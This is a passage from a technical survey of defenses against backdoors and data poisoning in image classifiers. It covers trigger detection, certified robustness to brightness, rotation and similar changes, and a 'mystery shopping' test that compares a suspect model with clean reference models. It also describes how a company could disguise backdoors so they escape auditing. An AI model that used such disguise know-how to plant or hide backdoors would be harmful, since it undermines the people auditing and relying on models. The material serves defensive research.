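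The attacker may not need to change the data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photo can make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Khaddaj and colleagues argue from such examples that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They support this with demonstrations but don't prove a formal impossibility theorem.

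Some existing defenses assume that poisoned examples look different inside the network. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that learning it makes the model worse on clean data. Partition voting needs every feature that matters for accuracy to appear in many training examples, because a certificate against r poisoned examples also limits what the model can learn from r honest ones. This makes it harder to learn a rare dog breed from only a few photos.

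Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example containing it improves the model's answers on other examples containing it. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data to see how the response grew with the number of training images containing the square. Their defense approximates this measure with less computation, then removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. If a natural feature is stronger than the attacker's trigger, the method removes the wrong examples. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a better trigger. This is true, but it doesn't help a user who needs the model to learn that feature.

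More specific assumptions can make detection quite accurate. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has a small set of images known to be clean. It reconstructs each training image's internal features from the clean ones and looks for images that deviate in a consistent way. Over twelve attacks, this caught more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged less than 2% of clean ones. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) assumes that the trigger is a natural object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Given a backdoored network, its method included the right object among its top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

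### Certificates for named transformations

A defender can sometimes certify a model against a large change if a few numbers can describe that change. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extends randomized smoothing to changes such as blur, brightness and rotation. The vote uses copies of the image with random amounts of the change, instead of copies with random noise in every pixel.

Brightness is the simplest case. Adding b to every pixel value and then adding c is the same as adding b + c, so the earlier proof applies with the brightness shift in place of the trigger. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, a class with 84% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.4. In a 224 by 224 color image, a brightness shift of 0.4 has an L2 size of about 155, far beyond any L2 certificate on such images. The certificate can cover a shift this large because the attacker may move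 the image only along one known line.

Rotation is harder because a rotated image needs new pixel values between the old ones. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 30. Li and colleagues therefore combine two kinds of certificate:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles.
2. Calculate the largest L2 difference between a rotation at any angle in the range and the nearest one on the list.
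3. Use ordinary randomized smoothing to show that every listed rotation gets the same label, with a radius larger than that difference.

The table shows results on 500 ImageNet photos, where an ordinary network had an accuracy of 74.4%.

| Change covered | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% |
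| Blur with a radius of up to 6 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| Rotation of up to 30 degrees either way | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| Change of scale, up to 30% either way | 50.8% | 26.4% |

These certificates apply to the finished model, so they would also cover a hidden trigger that consists of darkening or tilting the photo. But each one covers only the named change within the stated range, so the rotation certificate does not cover a tilted photo with a sticker on it. Li and colleagues certify rotation and brightness together with a further arbitrary change, with 26.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet, but that further change can have an L2 size of at most 0.05.

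The defender also has to choose a range in which the right answer stays the same. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a turn of 30 degrees, but becomes a 9 after 180. Nobody has a short list of numbers that describes every version of a trigger such as a pair of sunglasses or a news topic. WaNet's distortion can be described by the 32 numbers in its grid, but Li and colleagues didn't test it, and sampling 32 numbers densely would take far more work than sampling one angle.

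### Comparison with reference models

Another approach is to compare a suspect model with models known to be clean. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) imagine a consumer protection agency that secretly orders a model from a company that trains models for customers. The agency supplies the data and knows the full training procedure, but not which trigger the company might use.

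In the experiments, the company planted a backdoor by adding unrelated images to one class, for example pictures of fruit and vegetables labeled "horse". The agency tests for this as follows:

1. Train 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones with the same procedure, using triggers of its own choice.
2. Generate images that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class, but whose internal features differ from those of real images in that class.
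3. Run the suspect model and the clean models on these images and measure how much their scores differ.
4. Raise the alarm if the typical difference exceeds a threshold set with the agency's own 28 models.

With the fruit backdoor, the images generated for the horse class looked like fruit. A clean model would not be expected to classify them as horses, so its scores were very different from the backdoored model's.

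Berta and colleagues score detection by adding the share of backdoored models caught to the share of clean models passed, then subtracting 1. The score is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. The table compares the test, run with two different choices of images, against K-Arm, an existing detector that searches for small triggers.

| Models | Generated images | Ordinary test images | K-Arm |
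|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.86 | 1.00 | −0.07 |
| ImageNette, ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| ImageNette, adversarial training | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ImageNette, some backdoors disguised | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

In the last row, some of the backdoored models came from a company that knew the test. It first trained a clean model, then trained the backdoored one to imitate the clean one's scores on ordinary data. This made the test much less effective with ordinary images, and it worked better with generated ones. A score of 0.72 means that the test judged 43 of 50 models correctly, using 180 reference models. With only 28 reference models, the average score was 0.68.

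The method did poorly on a face recognition task with 100 people, where generated images scored only 0.07. Images from the training set scored highest there, at 0.71, but an agency would have to know in advance to choose them. Most of the other figures come from 28 models each, so even a perfect score is consistent with a true value of about 0.8.

These results are experimental and don't prove that the test catches any particular backdoor. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that a better disguise may exist and that they could try only a few of the endless possible triggers. The test could also flag a model because the company cut training short to save money. It takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, though the agency can reuse its reference models as long as the task stays secret. The test can't assess a model trained on a company's private data, because the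 agency would need that data to train the reference models. A company that recognizes the agency's order can train that one model honestly and put backdoors in the models it sells to everyone else.
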